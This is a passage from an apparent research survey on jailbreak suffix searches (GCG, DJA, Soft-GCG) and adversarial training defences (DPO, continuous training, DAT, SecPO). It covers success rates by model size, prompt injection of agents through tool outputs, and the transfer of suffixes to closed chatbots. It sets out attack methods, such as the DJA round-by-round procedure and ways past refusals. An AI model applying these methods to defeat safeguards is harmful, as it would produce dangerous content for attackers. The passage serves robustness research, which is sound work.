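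The effect of compute was much more regular than the effect of size. For every model and attack, success rose smoothly as the search ran longer. Howe and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds of success:

$$\log_{10} \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10} \kappa + b$$

Here ρ is the success rate, κ is the compute spent on the attack, and *a* and *b* are constants for one model and task. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and a search succeeds 1% of the time. Using a hundred times as much compute multiplies the odds of success by ten, which raises the success rate to about 9%. Another factor of a hundred raises it to about 50%. A single measurement of 1% therefore can't show whether the model is robust or whether the search would succeed much more often with more compute.

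On Pythia, larger models needed more steps to reach a given success rate. On the Qwen2.5 classifiers, the number of steps was similar at all sizes, so attacking a larger classifier took more compute almost entirely because each step took more.

### Two studies in which success fell with size

Tan and colleagues concluded that larger models resist GCG better. They compared three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, on which their attacks had low success rates. They repeated each attack ten times with different random seeds. GPT-4o judged the answers and also wrote the requests for harmful code.

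| Model | AdvBench | Requests for harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | 12.3% |

They attribute the decline to a more complicated loss landscape in larger models, where a search gets stuck more easily. They did not measure the landscape, and the results on code fit this explanation poorly. Between the two small models, success fell by 23 points on AdvBench but by less than 3 on code, a drop within the variation between runs. If the larger model were simply harder to optimise against, the search should have struggled more with both kinds of request.

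Tan and colleagues suggest another reason for the higher rates on code. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning often includes a check for whether an answer would be harmful, and harmful intent is harder to recognise in a programming task. If they are right, the subject of the request and the model's safety training on that subject would matter at least as much as size.

The three models also come from three companies and differ in training data, safety training and vocabulary. Only GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers. The study tested no model between 1 and 20 billion parameters, so any of these differences could explain the drop from 39.9% to 4.0%. The search was also short. At 100 tokens per candidate, its 200 steps of 100 candidates would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs on GPT-OSS-20B, a thirtieth of the compute for a standard GCG search on a 7-billion-parameter model.

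Cakar and colleagues avoided comparing different model families by testing Soft-GCG, their blended-token search, on Google's Gemma 3 models alone. After 500 steps, the success rate was 100% on the model with 270 million parameters, 57.7% at 1 billion, 33.6% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. They did not test the 27-billion-parameter model because the search had already failed at 12 billion.

The smallest model's figure means little, because the model produced incoherent text after the attack and the researchers again counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The zero for the 12-billion-parameter model is more informative, because such a lenient rule would usually have counted even a partial success. It shows that this search failed on that model, though a better or longer one might have succeeded.

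The search may have been too weak. Cakar and colleagues chose its settings from trials on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where 2,000 steps gave more consistent results than 500, but they used 500 on Gemma. They also mention Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, about twice the size of Llama 3's. Soft-GCG adjusts a number for each token in the vocabulary at each position, so a 20-token suffix requires more than 5 million numbers. The large vocabulary could make all the Gemma models harder to attack, but it can't explain the differences between them, because they share it.

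Differences in set-up can change success rates as much as model size appears to in either study. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collected published success rates for GCG on AdvBench against a single model, Llama-2-7B, and found that they ranged from 23.7% to 88%. This 64-point gap is larger than the drop from Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-OSS-20B in Tan and colleagues' results.

### Searching until the attack succeeds

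A search with no limit on its length avoids part of this problem, because the researcher can compare how long it takes on each model. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, did this with 40 models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their method, DJA, works in rounds:

1. Send the model the request with the current suffix and sample 30 answers. If none is harmful enough, sample more, up to 100.
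2. Score the answers for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal, and make the opening of the best one the new target string.
3. Use gradients for up to ten steps to make that target more likely.
4. If several rounds bring no progress, lengthen the suffix.

The target is always something the model already writes occasionally, so the search starts much closer to success than it would with a fixed opening such as "Sure, here is". DJA eventually succeeded on all 100 AdvBench requests for every model. The average number of rounds varied widely, as these three families show:

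| Parameters | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6B | 2.0 | 2.2 | not tested |
| 1.5–1.7B | 3.2 | 4.6 | not tested |
| 3–4B | 4.2 | 10.1 | not tested |
| 7–8B | 8.0 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| 14B | 17.4 | 8.6 | 24.1 |
| 32B | 55.6 | 11.3 | 6.1 |

In the Qwen2.5 family, the search needed more rounds at every step up in size. The largest model has 64 times the parameters of the smallest and needed 29 times as many rounds. If the compute per round is proportional to the number of parameters, the search on the largest model took about 1,800 times as much compute as the search on the smallest. The true ratio may be lower, because Xiu and colleagues list a surrogate model as the source of the gradients, and the surrogate need not grow with the target.

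A fixed limit on search rounds can make a model look robust when the search only needs more rounds to succeed. GPT-OSS-20B was the hardest of the 40 models, taking an average of 65 rounds, with a median of 31 and a maximum of 402. A 30-round limit would have given a success rate of about 50% on GPT-OSS-20B and 100% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which never needed more than 22 rounds.

The 100% figures call for some caution. Each further round gives the model another chance to produce a harmful answer by luck. The researchers also judged success with their own scorer, which rates the same five qualities that DJA uses to choose its targets. Harmfulness has a weight of 0.4 in the final score and the other four qualities 0.15 each, so an entirely harmless answer with full marks for everything else would score 0.6, exactly the threshold for success. A stricter judge might have found some failures, particularly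 among the hardest requests.

### Models with 20 billion parameters or more

Other results also suggest that token search can achieve far more than GCG's 4% on a model the size of GPT-OSS-20B. *Claudini* reports searches on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a related reasoning model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. With a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per request, the best published method got the model to pass 48% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the best agent-written algorithm got it to pass 80%.

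The target string in those searches skipped the model's reasoning and went straight to the verdict "safe", so the search didn't have to find a suffix that would still work after a long chain of reasoning. This is easier than getting a harmful answer from GPT-OSS-20B itself, because the model only has to produce a short fixed output.

Shilov and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-20B with prompt injection instead of harmful requests. They hid an instruction and a 120-token suffix in a tool's output, such as a list of bank transactions. They counted a case as a success if any suffix saved during the search made the model carry out the instruction. With 10¹⁷ FLOPs per case, the search succeeded in more than 80% of 100 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, and in 95% of 100 cases from InjecAgent, another benchmark.

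The suffix had to make the model write a complete tool call with the right arguments. This is harder than getting a model to output a single word, as *Claudini*'s algorithms did with Meta-SecAlign-70B in every case, but it still doesn't require the model to compose a harmful answer.

The same search needed much more compute on Llama-3.3-70B. A budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs would allow only about 700 forward passes on a 1,000-token prompt without caching. Shilov and colleagues therefore raised the budget fiftyfold, to 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, but could still run only 20 AgentDojo cases, of which the search succeeded in 12.

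Llama-3.3-70B uses about 23 times as many parameters per token as GPT-OSS-20B, so a compute budget 50 times as large processes roughly twice as many tokens. Fewer passes therefore can't explain the lower success rate. But with only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. The cases also differed from those for GPT-OSS-20B, and the researchers had developed the search on a version of GPT-OSS-20B, so it may suit that model better.

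*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a weaker result. It used GCG to look for one suffix that would work on 25 requests. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the answers averaged 0.29 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 on Qwen2.5-14B and 0.03 on Qwen2.5-32B. From these averages alone, the larger models appear almost immune.

However, the Qwen models agreed to help and then wrote about something else, such as Marvel characters or fitness. The suffix overcame the refusal but did not keep the model on the subject, which is a failure of the objective. Xiu and colleagues, who chose targets for their relevance and searched separately for each request, succeeded on both Qwen models.

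There is less direct evidence for still larger models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, using suffixes found on a related model with 4 billion. The 24% success rate therefore doesn't measure what a search on Qwen3-235B itself could find.

### Size or safety training

The results on Qwen2.5 suggest that much of the apparent effect of size comes from safety training. Howe and colleagues' classifiers, which had no safety training, needed a similar number of GCG steps at every size up to 14 billion parameters. Over the same range, the number of rounds rose from 2 to 17 for the chat models in Xiu and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different tasks and searches, so the comparison is loose, but it agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that robustness rose steadily with size only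 for the chat models.

Xiu and colleagues also tested two 32-billion-parameter models built on Qwen2.5-32B: Alibaba's chat version and a distilled model that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of a larger model. The two share an architecture, a vocabulary and their pretraining, but the distilled model took an average of 6 rounds and the chat version took 56. Differences in later training were enough to change the number of rounds about ninefold.

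Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average number of rounds ranged from 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B to 55 for the first Gemma-7B. The range was about as wide across the whole Qwen2.5 family, whose models have from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. An auditor could not have confidently predicted from a model's size alone how many rounds an attack would take.

Size may still matter indirectly if larger models learn more from the same safety training. Developers may also give their larger models more of it. Alibaba has not released the training data for Qwen2.5, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to give models of several sizes the same pretraining and safety training, then measure how much search each one withstands. Howe and colleagues came closest to this. They adversarially trained their Pythia classifiers and found that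 the larger ones needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness.

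## What changes after safety training

Later training alone can make one model much harder to attack than another, as it did with the two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. Developers use several methods to teach models to refuse, and some make models much more resistant to a token search than others.

### The probability of a compliant opening

A suffix works when it makes a compliant opening such as "Sure" more likely than a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log *p*(*r* | *x*), where *x* is a harmful request and *r* is an example refusal. The compliant answer doesn't appear in this formula, so its opening becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Once the first token of the refusal has a probability of 0.99, "Sure" can have at most 0.01, which is a loss of at least 4.6 on that token. Each training step pushes "Sure" down in proportion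 to its current probability, so the push weakens as that probability shrinks.

In RLHF, the model generates its own answers during training, and training makes an answer less likely when the reward model gives it a low score. This directly reduces the probability of answers that comply with harmful requests, but only while the model still generates some of them.

DPO includes the bad answer in the loss:

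$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m) \qquad m = \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here *y*ᵥᵥ is the accepted answer (usually written with a subscript w, for "win"), *y*ₗ is the rejected one, and *p*ᵣₑ𝒻 is the probability under a reference model, normally the model before this training. The function σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), and β controls how close the model stays to the reference. The margin *m* grows as the model favours the accepted answer more than the reference did.

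The strength of each DPO step depends on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. If the two answers differ starting at the first token, the push against the rejected token doesn't weaken just because that token is already improbable. DPO can therefore lower the probability of "Sure" from one in a hundred to one in a million, where the loss on that token is 13.8.

All these methods act only on the prompts used in training. Developers hope the lower probability carries over to other prompts, and a token search looks for prompts where it doesn't. Adversarial training uses the same kinds of loss but adds attacked prompts to the training data.

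### GCG on preference-optimised models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, ran GCG on 13 open chat models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Developers had trained six of them for safety with RLHF or DPO: two sizes of Google's Gemma, two of Llama 2, and two versions of Starling-7B. The other seven, including Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala, had no safety training of this kind.

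Each search optimized one 20-token suffix to work on 25 harmful requests. It used GCG's usual 512 candidates per step and ran for up to 24 hours, or about 1,730 steps on average. The researchers chose the requests from a curated part of AdvBench, because 25 of the requests in the original AdvBench contain the word "bomb". Llama-Guard, a classifier model, labeled the answers safe or unsafe.

Some of the models comply with harmful requests even without a suffix. Meade and colleagues therefore counted only the increase:

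$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without}})$$

If a model complies with 20% of the plain requests and 50% of the requests with the suffix, the suffix scores 30%. The table shows the results for the six preference-optimised models. Each row gives the model used for the search, and each column the model that received the suffix.

| Searched on | Gemma-2B | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Starling-α | Starling-β |
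|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 50.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 0% | 44.0% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 29.3% | 0% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Starling-α | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Starling-β | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 48.0% | 32.0% |

Each number is an average over three suffixes and 25 requests, so the 4.0% for Llama-2-13B is 3 cases out of 75. Two of the three searches on that model produced no harmful answers in 24 hours.

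The suffixes rarely worked on any other model in the group, even within a family. The main exception was Starling-β, whose suffixes worked on Starling-α in 48% of cases, more often than Starling-α's own, but Starling-α's suffixes never worked on Starling-β. Some of the zeros are weak evidence about transfer, because the suffixes from Llama-2-13B barely worked even on that model. They failed on four of the other five models and did slightly better on Starling-α, at 9.3%. The Gemma-2B results are better evidence, because those suffixes worked for half the requests on Gemma-2B itself and for none on either Llama model.

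Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco had almost no effect on any of the six models. They worked on some of the other models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B, but not on OpenChat-3.5. BEAST gave similar results, as did AutoDAN, which repeatedly rewrites fluent prompts and keeps the best.

Zou and colleagues had reported much better transfer, so Meade and colleagues repeated part of the earlier experiment. They searched for suffixes using two Guanaco and two Vicuna models together for 500 steps, tested each suffix on 388 new requests, and counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The table gives results for the best of three suffixes.

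| Model | No suffix, Meade | No suffix, Zou | With suffix, Meade | With suffix, Zou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | 13.4% | 23.0% | 94.6% | 89.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.8% | 1.0% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.3% | 3.0% | 83.2% | 95.5% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 7.2% | 9.0% | 87.6% | 65.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | not reported | 0% | not reported |

The earlier results replicate, and Meade and colleagues conclude that the two studies disagree because theirs covers more models. But the replication used Guanaco-7B and both Vicuna models in the search for suffixes, so the high success rates on those models show only that a suffix works on new requests. In the table, only MPT and Llama-2 test whether it transfers to new models. The suffix worked on MPT, which had no preference optimisation for safety, and failed completely on Llama-2.

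The result of the direct search on Llama-2-7B-Chat is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Meade and colleagues found that one shared suffix raised the success rate by 29% on average, while Zou and colleagues had reported 88% success on the 25 requests used in their search. Meade and colleagues used more varied requests and a different judge, and they averaged over three suffixes. Luck may account for much of the rest of the difference, since Li and colleagues had got very different rates from repeated searches on this model. Later searches with better target strings succeeded on nearly every request to the same model, although they looked for a separate suffix for each request. Preference optimisation clearly made the model harder to attack with GCG, but some suffixes still work.

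### Fine-tuning on example answers

Meade and colleagues then looked at models trained to refuse using only supervised fine-tuning. They trained several themselves from the base version of Llama-2-7B. For Saferpaca-7B, they added a few hundred examples of safe answers to an ordinary instruction dataset. For SelfAlign-7B, they used answers a base model had written from a short set of human guidelines. For DistilLlama2-7B, they used answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, to find out whether training a model to imitate its refusals also reproduces its resistance to suffixes.

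Without a suffix, most of these models looked safe. Across five sets of harmful requests, DistilLlama2 gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time, Saferpaca 2.1% and SelfAlign 4.8%. The rates for the preference-optimised models were similar, at 0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.0% for Starling-β. Vicuna and Koala were less safe, at 12% and 20%.

After only 100 steps, GCG suffixes had raised the attack success rate by at least 40% on the fine-tuned models but had not raised it on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-β. DistilLlama2 had learned to refuse almost as reliably as its teacher but was much easier to attack, so an auditor can't infer a model's resistance to suffixes from how often it refuses plain requests.

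The suffixes also worked on requests not used in the search. Meade and colleagues tested them on 25 more AdvBench requests and four other sets, including 178 requests for hate speech. On all four models in the main comparison, the success rate was higher on the new AdvBench requests than on the original 25. The rate was clearly lower on only one of the other sets, which came from conversations with an early AI assistant. All the requests were similar in length and style, so the suffixes might do worse on longer ones. Llama-Guard also didn't check whether answers were relevant to the requests, so some successes may have been toxic but useless.

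Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data twice, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO, a form of preference optimisation. GCG broke both versions about equally fast and equally often, which counts against the idea that preference optimisation makes models robust and fine-tuning doesn't. This is the study's only comparison that changes just the training method. The researchers suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work well. If so, much of the difference between the commercial chat models and the others could come from how much safety training they had, including the long human testing that some of them went through.

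### Training a model never to say "purple"

Harmful answers are hard to define, so when an attack succeeds, it can be unclear whether the training failed or targeted the wrong behavior. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) avoids this ambiguity by defining an answer as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple".

Researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that include the word "purple", and two answers to each, one with the word and one without. They then used DPO to train three models with 7 billion parameters to prefer the answers without it. The models were Vicuna, Llama-2-Chat and Llama-IT, a version of the first LLaMA that follows instructions. Before this training, the models avoided the word on 11 to 15% of the test questions. Afterwards, all three avoided it on 100% and still gave sensible answers. For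 example, when asked what red and blue make, one model described a colour between the two.

Kim and colleagues then used GCG to find a suffix that makes the answer start with "Purple". With this suffix, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time, but the search took more effort than before. The table gives settings with which the search easily found a working suffix. PPO is the reinforcement learning method commonly used in RLHF, and here it used a reward model that never made a mistake.

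| Training | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 tokens, 100 steps | 20 tokens, 50 steps | 50 tokens, 100 steps |
| PPO | 50 tokens, 200 steps | 50 tokens, 200 steps | 50 tokens, 200 steps |
| DPO | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 100 tokens, 1,000 steps | 200 tokens, 1,500 steps |
| DPO, then adversarial training | 300 tokens, 2,300 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | no success in 3,000 steps |

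A standard search with 20 tokens and 500 steps would have been much less likely to succeed on the DPO models, and an auditor who used one might have concluded that the training worked. On Llama-2-Chat, even a long suffix wasn't enough when the search started from the usual row of exclamation marks. The researchers first experimented with prompts by hand until the model came close to saying the word, then started GCG from that prompt.

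Training on a tenth of the dataset was enough for the model to score perfectly on ordinary questions. The search took longer when the model was trained on more data, but it still reached a 100% success rate with additional steps.

For the adversarial training in the last row, Kim and colleagues attached suffixes they had already found to half of the training questions and continued with DPO. The models then avoided the word on 100% of test questions with 10 unseen suffixes, which came from the same kind of search on the models before adversarial training. But when the researchers searched again on the adversarially trained models, Llama-IT avoided the word only 8.7% of the time and Vicuna never did.

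Llama-2-Chat was the exception. Neither GCG nor handwritten prompts could make it output "purple", although it produced oddly capitalized versions, such as "PUrPLE". Kim and colleagues succeeded only after removing the chat template, which someone with the weights can do but a user of a hosted chatbot normally can't.

Adversarial training on suffixes also made the models less robust to a simple change of language. The researchers translated the questions into French and checked whether the models would say "violet". After DPO alone, the models avoided the word at least 98% of the time. After adversarial training, this fell to 68% for Llama-IT, 73% for Llama-2-Chat and 25% for Vicuna.

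### Repeating the search during training

Kim and colleagues collected their suffixes once, before adversarial training began. Adversarial training usually works as a loop, in which the developer attacks the latest version of the model, trains on the results and then attacks again. Howe and colleagues did this with their Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers. Each round had four steps:

1. Run GCG on the current model to produce 200 new attacked examples.
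2. Add them to a pool with the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw 1,000 training examples from the pool and from the ordinary data, favouring attacked examples that are recent or that the model still gets wrong.
4. Train the model on these examples, save it and start the next round.

By the fourth round, attacked examples made up 80% of the training set. GCG became less likely to succeed as the model improved, so the researchers also lengthened the searches from 8 steps to 64.

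On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of training. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary examples stayed the same or improved. The models also did better against GCG searches of 128 steps, twice as long as any used in training. All these searches were short, though, and success still rose smoothly with attack compute after training, so the rate below 5% is specific to the search budget used to measure it.

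Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given success rate. They still needed more compute in total, because each round uses more on a larger model. If a model with ten times the parameters needs half as many rounds, for example, its training takes about five times as many FLOPs. Large models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but training didn't widen the gap.

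A deployed model will also face attacks that its developer didn't use in training. Howe and colleagues found that training models against GCG also protected them, at every size, against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against random tokens gave much less protection against GCG. It cut GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75% and helped larger models even less.

Robustness also depended on where the tokens were placed. When the researchers moved GCG's tokens from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came before the text. The researchers ran this prefix test only once because it took a lot of compute, but it suggests that the models had partly learned to ignore strange text at the end. A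 developer who trains only against suffixes may leave a model open to searches such as SlotGCG, which place their tokens anywhere in the request.

### When both sides have more compute

Howe and colleagues also measured how the cost of an attack rises as the developer spends more on adversarial training. For each model size, they estimated how much compute GCG needed to reach a 2% success rate after each amount of training. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line:

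$$\log A = s \log D + c_N$$

Here *A* is the compute used to attack one input, *D* is the compute the developer has spent on adversarial training, *s* is the slope, and *c* depends on the model's size *N*.

A slope of 1 would mean that when the developer doubles the training compute *D*, the attacker must also double their own compute *A* to keep succeeding 2% of the time. Every measured slope was below 1, so at any fixed model size, equal proportional growth in compute favours the attacker. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, for example, an attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much compute after the developer doubled theirs, and an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more than 2% of the time. The slopes were even worse for the developer when the attacker put the tokens in a place not used in training.

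With the same amount of adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues infer that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

That extrapolation assumes that the trend continues beyond the largest model measured, which had 11.6 billion parameters. It also assumes that attackers keep using GCG. A more efficient search algorithm could cut the compute an attacker needs by, say, a factor of ten at every model size, and the agents in *Claudini* found large improvements of this kind on some models. Better algorithms could also help the developer, since Howe and colleagues mention that GCG is an inefficient way to produce training examples.

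The comparison also treats the developer's and the attacker's effort as equivalent. The developer does adversarial training once and benefits on every later prompt, while the attacker has to repeat the attack for each input. But the attacker may need only one success, which takes about 50 inputs on average at a 2% success rate. The evidence comes from classifiers on tasks such as spam detection, where an attack only has to change a label. The study did not measure the slope for attacks that make a chat model write harmful answers.

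### Attacking embeddings during training

Finding the attacked prompts is the compute-intensive part of the loop. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, put the fastest gradient-based searches at about one GPU-minute per example. Attacking each of the roughly 19,000 examples in their dataset once would take about 320 GPU-hours.

Continuous adversarial training avoids the search over tokens by adding a small vector δ to the prompt's embeddings and adjusting δ by ordinary gradient descent (*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, 2026). The altered embeddings don't have to match any real token, so each attack takes only a few steps. Latent adversarial training does the same to activations inside the model. *MixAT* (2025) combines continuous attacks with attacks on real tokens.

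Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, give the loss for the continuous method as:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \log p(y \mid x + \delta) - \log p(r \mid x + \delta)$$

Here *y* is a compliant answer and *r* is a refusal. Training first searches for the δ that maximizes this loss, then changes the weights to reduce it. This lowers the probability of compliance for the altered embeddings that make compliance most likely. A second term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to what it was.

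There is some theoretical reason to expect training to protect against attacks it didn't include. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on suffixes of one length can protect against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length. Doubling the training length would then roughly quadruple the protected length.

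Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues compared GCG with PAIR and a later attack, inpainting, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 harmful requests. Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. The attacker supplies a harmful answer, and the diffusion model fills in a prompt that could naturally have come before it. The last column shows how often each model answered harmless requests that look harmful.

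| Training | GCG | PAIR | Inpainting | Any of five attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Continuous training cut GCG's success rate by about 90%, even though the training used no token search. It barely affected inpainting, whose prompts are ordinary sentences. Zephyr R2D2, which was trained against GCG, had shown the same pattern two years earlier. Adding real GCG prompts to the training, as MixAT does, did not change GCG's success rate and changed inpainting's only modestly.

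Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues propose DAT, which generates natural prompts with a diffusion model and then applies continuous adversarial training to them by attacking their embeddings. Both parts are necessary. Without the attacks on embeddings, GCG succeeded 20% of the time, and an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT reduced the rate at which at least one of the five attacks succeeded from 100% to 18%, while continuous training alone reduced it to 93% and MixAT to 75%.

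DAT had an advantage in this test because its training prompts came from the same inpainting technique as the strongest attack, though with different requests. The other models were not trained on such prompts. All the adversarially trained models also refused many more harmless requests, so part of their safety may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious. The low GCG success rates come from a single version of GCG, and a better search might raise them, as ADC+ did on R2D2.

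### Changing the reference model in DPO

Meta-SecAlign, which *Claudini*'s algorithms had defeated, was trained with DPO. Its developers put simple injected instructions into documents and trained the model to prefer the answer that ignores them. Chen and colleagues argue that the reference model in the DPO loss limited what this training could achieve. DPO rewards a change relative to the undefended model's behaviour on the same injected prompt, and that model tends to follow the injection.

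The SecPO loss still scores the new model on the injected prompt, but it scores the undefended model on the clean prompt, without the injection. An ideal model would respond to both prompts in the same way, so the undefended model's response to the clean prompt shows how an ideal model would respond to the injected one.

Suppose, for example, that the undefended model's log-probability for the good answer is 40 lower than for the bad one when the injection is present, and 40 higher when it isn't. Training has now put the good answer 20 ahead on the injected prompt, and β is 0.1. DPO compares 20 with −40, so β*m* is 6 and the next step has only 0.25% of full strength. SecPO compares 20 with +40, so β*m* is −2 and the next step still has 88% of full strength. SecPO therefore keeps pushing the bad answer down after DPO has nearly stopped. In a real training run on Llama-3.1-8B, the average log-probability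 of the bad answer fell to about −400 with DPO and −700 with SecPO.

Chen and colleagues combined this loss with a new adversarial training loop. They too tried attacks on embeddings but found them ineffective for this purpose, so they used PAIR, with a Gemini model that rewrote each injection over 30 rounds, eight versions at a time. Training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, excluding the computation on Google's side.

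The evaluation used three attacks that were not part of the training. Two revise the injection up to 800 times, and the third trains a separate attacker model by reinforcement learning. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate was 89.6% after Meta-SecAlign's training and 10.5% after the new training. The prompts from this run also worked as a fixed training set for the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where the average fell from 92.6% to 9.2%. On tasks for AI agents, one of the attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% after Meta-SecAlign's training. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. The stronger training attacks and the new loss each contributed to the improvement.

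These are the best results so far for a model that seemed well defended until it failed under stronger attacks, but none of the three main attacks is a token search. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker doesn't have the model's weights, and they expect filters to catch unreadable suffixes. They report that the new training also made the model more robust to GCG. They have released the weights, so anyone can now test the new model with the algorithms that defeated Meta-SecAlign.

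## Whether prompts found on one model work on another

An outsider who wants to test a closed model usually searches on an open one and tries the results on the closed one. It is easy to confuse the question of whether this works with two others. Suppose a search on model *M* for the request *q* returns the suffix *s*, and let *M*′ be a new model and *q*′ a new request. Three separate claims are possible:

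- The algorithm generalises: a new search on *M*′ also finds a suffix that works there.
- The suffix transfers: *s* works on *M*′ with no further search.
- The suffix is universal: *s* works on *M* when it follows *q*′.

A suffix can work on the model it was optimized on without being transferable to other models or universal across requests. GCG found working suffixes on both Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, but in Meade and colleagues' tests the suffixes from Gemma-2B never worked on Llama-2. The agent-written algorithms in *Claudini* defeated Meta-SecAlign by searching on it directly, which shows only that a search can succeed on the model it is run on. An attacker who reuses one suffix for many requests to a closed chatbot needs it to be both transferable and universal.

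### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Jones and colleagues ran a small test of whether prompts found with ARCA on one model work on another. They took 100 three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce two-token toxic comments and gave them to a much larger model, GPT-3 davinci-002. GPT-3 produced the same first token as GPT-2 for half of the prompts and toxic text for a fifth. Sometimes it expressed the same insult in different words.

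Some failures of a small model also occur in a larger one with different training data. The study didn't compare ARCA's prompts with ordinary ones, so it doesn't show how many of these failures could have been found without ARCA. The search for these prompts also allowed offensive ones, which may get offensive continuations from many models.

### GCG on the closed chatbots of 2023

Zou and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale. They ran two searches on a pair of Vicuna models and a third on the same pair plus two Guanaco models, each time looking for one suffix that worked on 25 requests. They then tried the three suffixes on 388 new requests to five closed models:

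| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
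| Any of up to four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row, which gives the highest rates, allows up to four attempts per request, one with each of the three short suffixes and one with the joined suffix. PaLM 2 had more chances to fail because the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted the attack as a success if any was harmful. If each answer had a 5% chance of being harmful, at least one of the eight would be harmful about a third of the time.

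Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which would make it an unusually good surrogate. Adding the Guanaco models to the search raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, so the choice of surrogate mattered. All five closed models were superseded long ago, and these rates are weak evidence of how vulnerable current chatbots are.

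### Suffixes found for a single request

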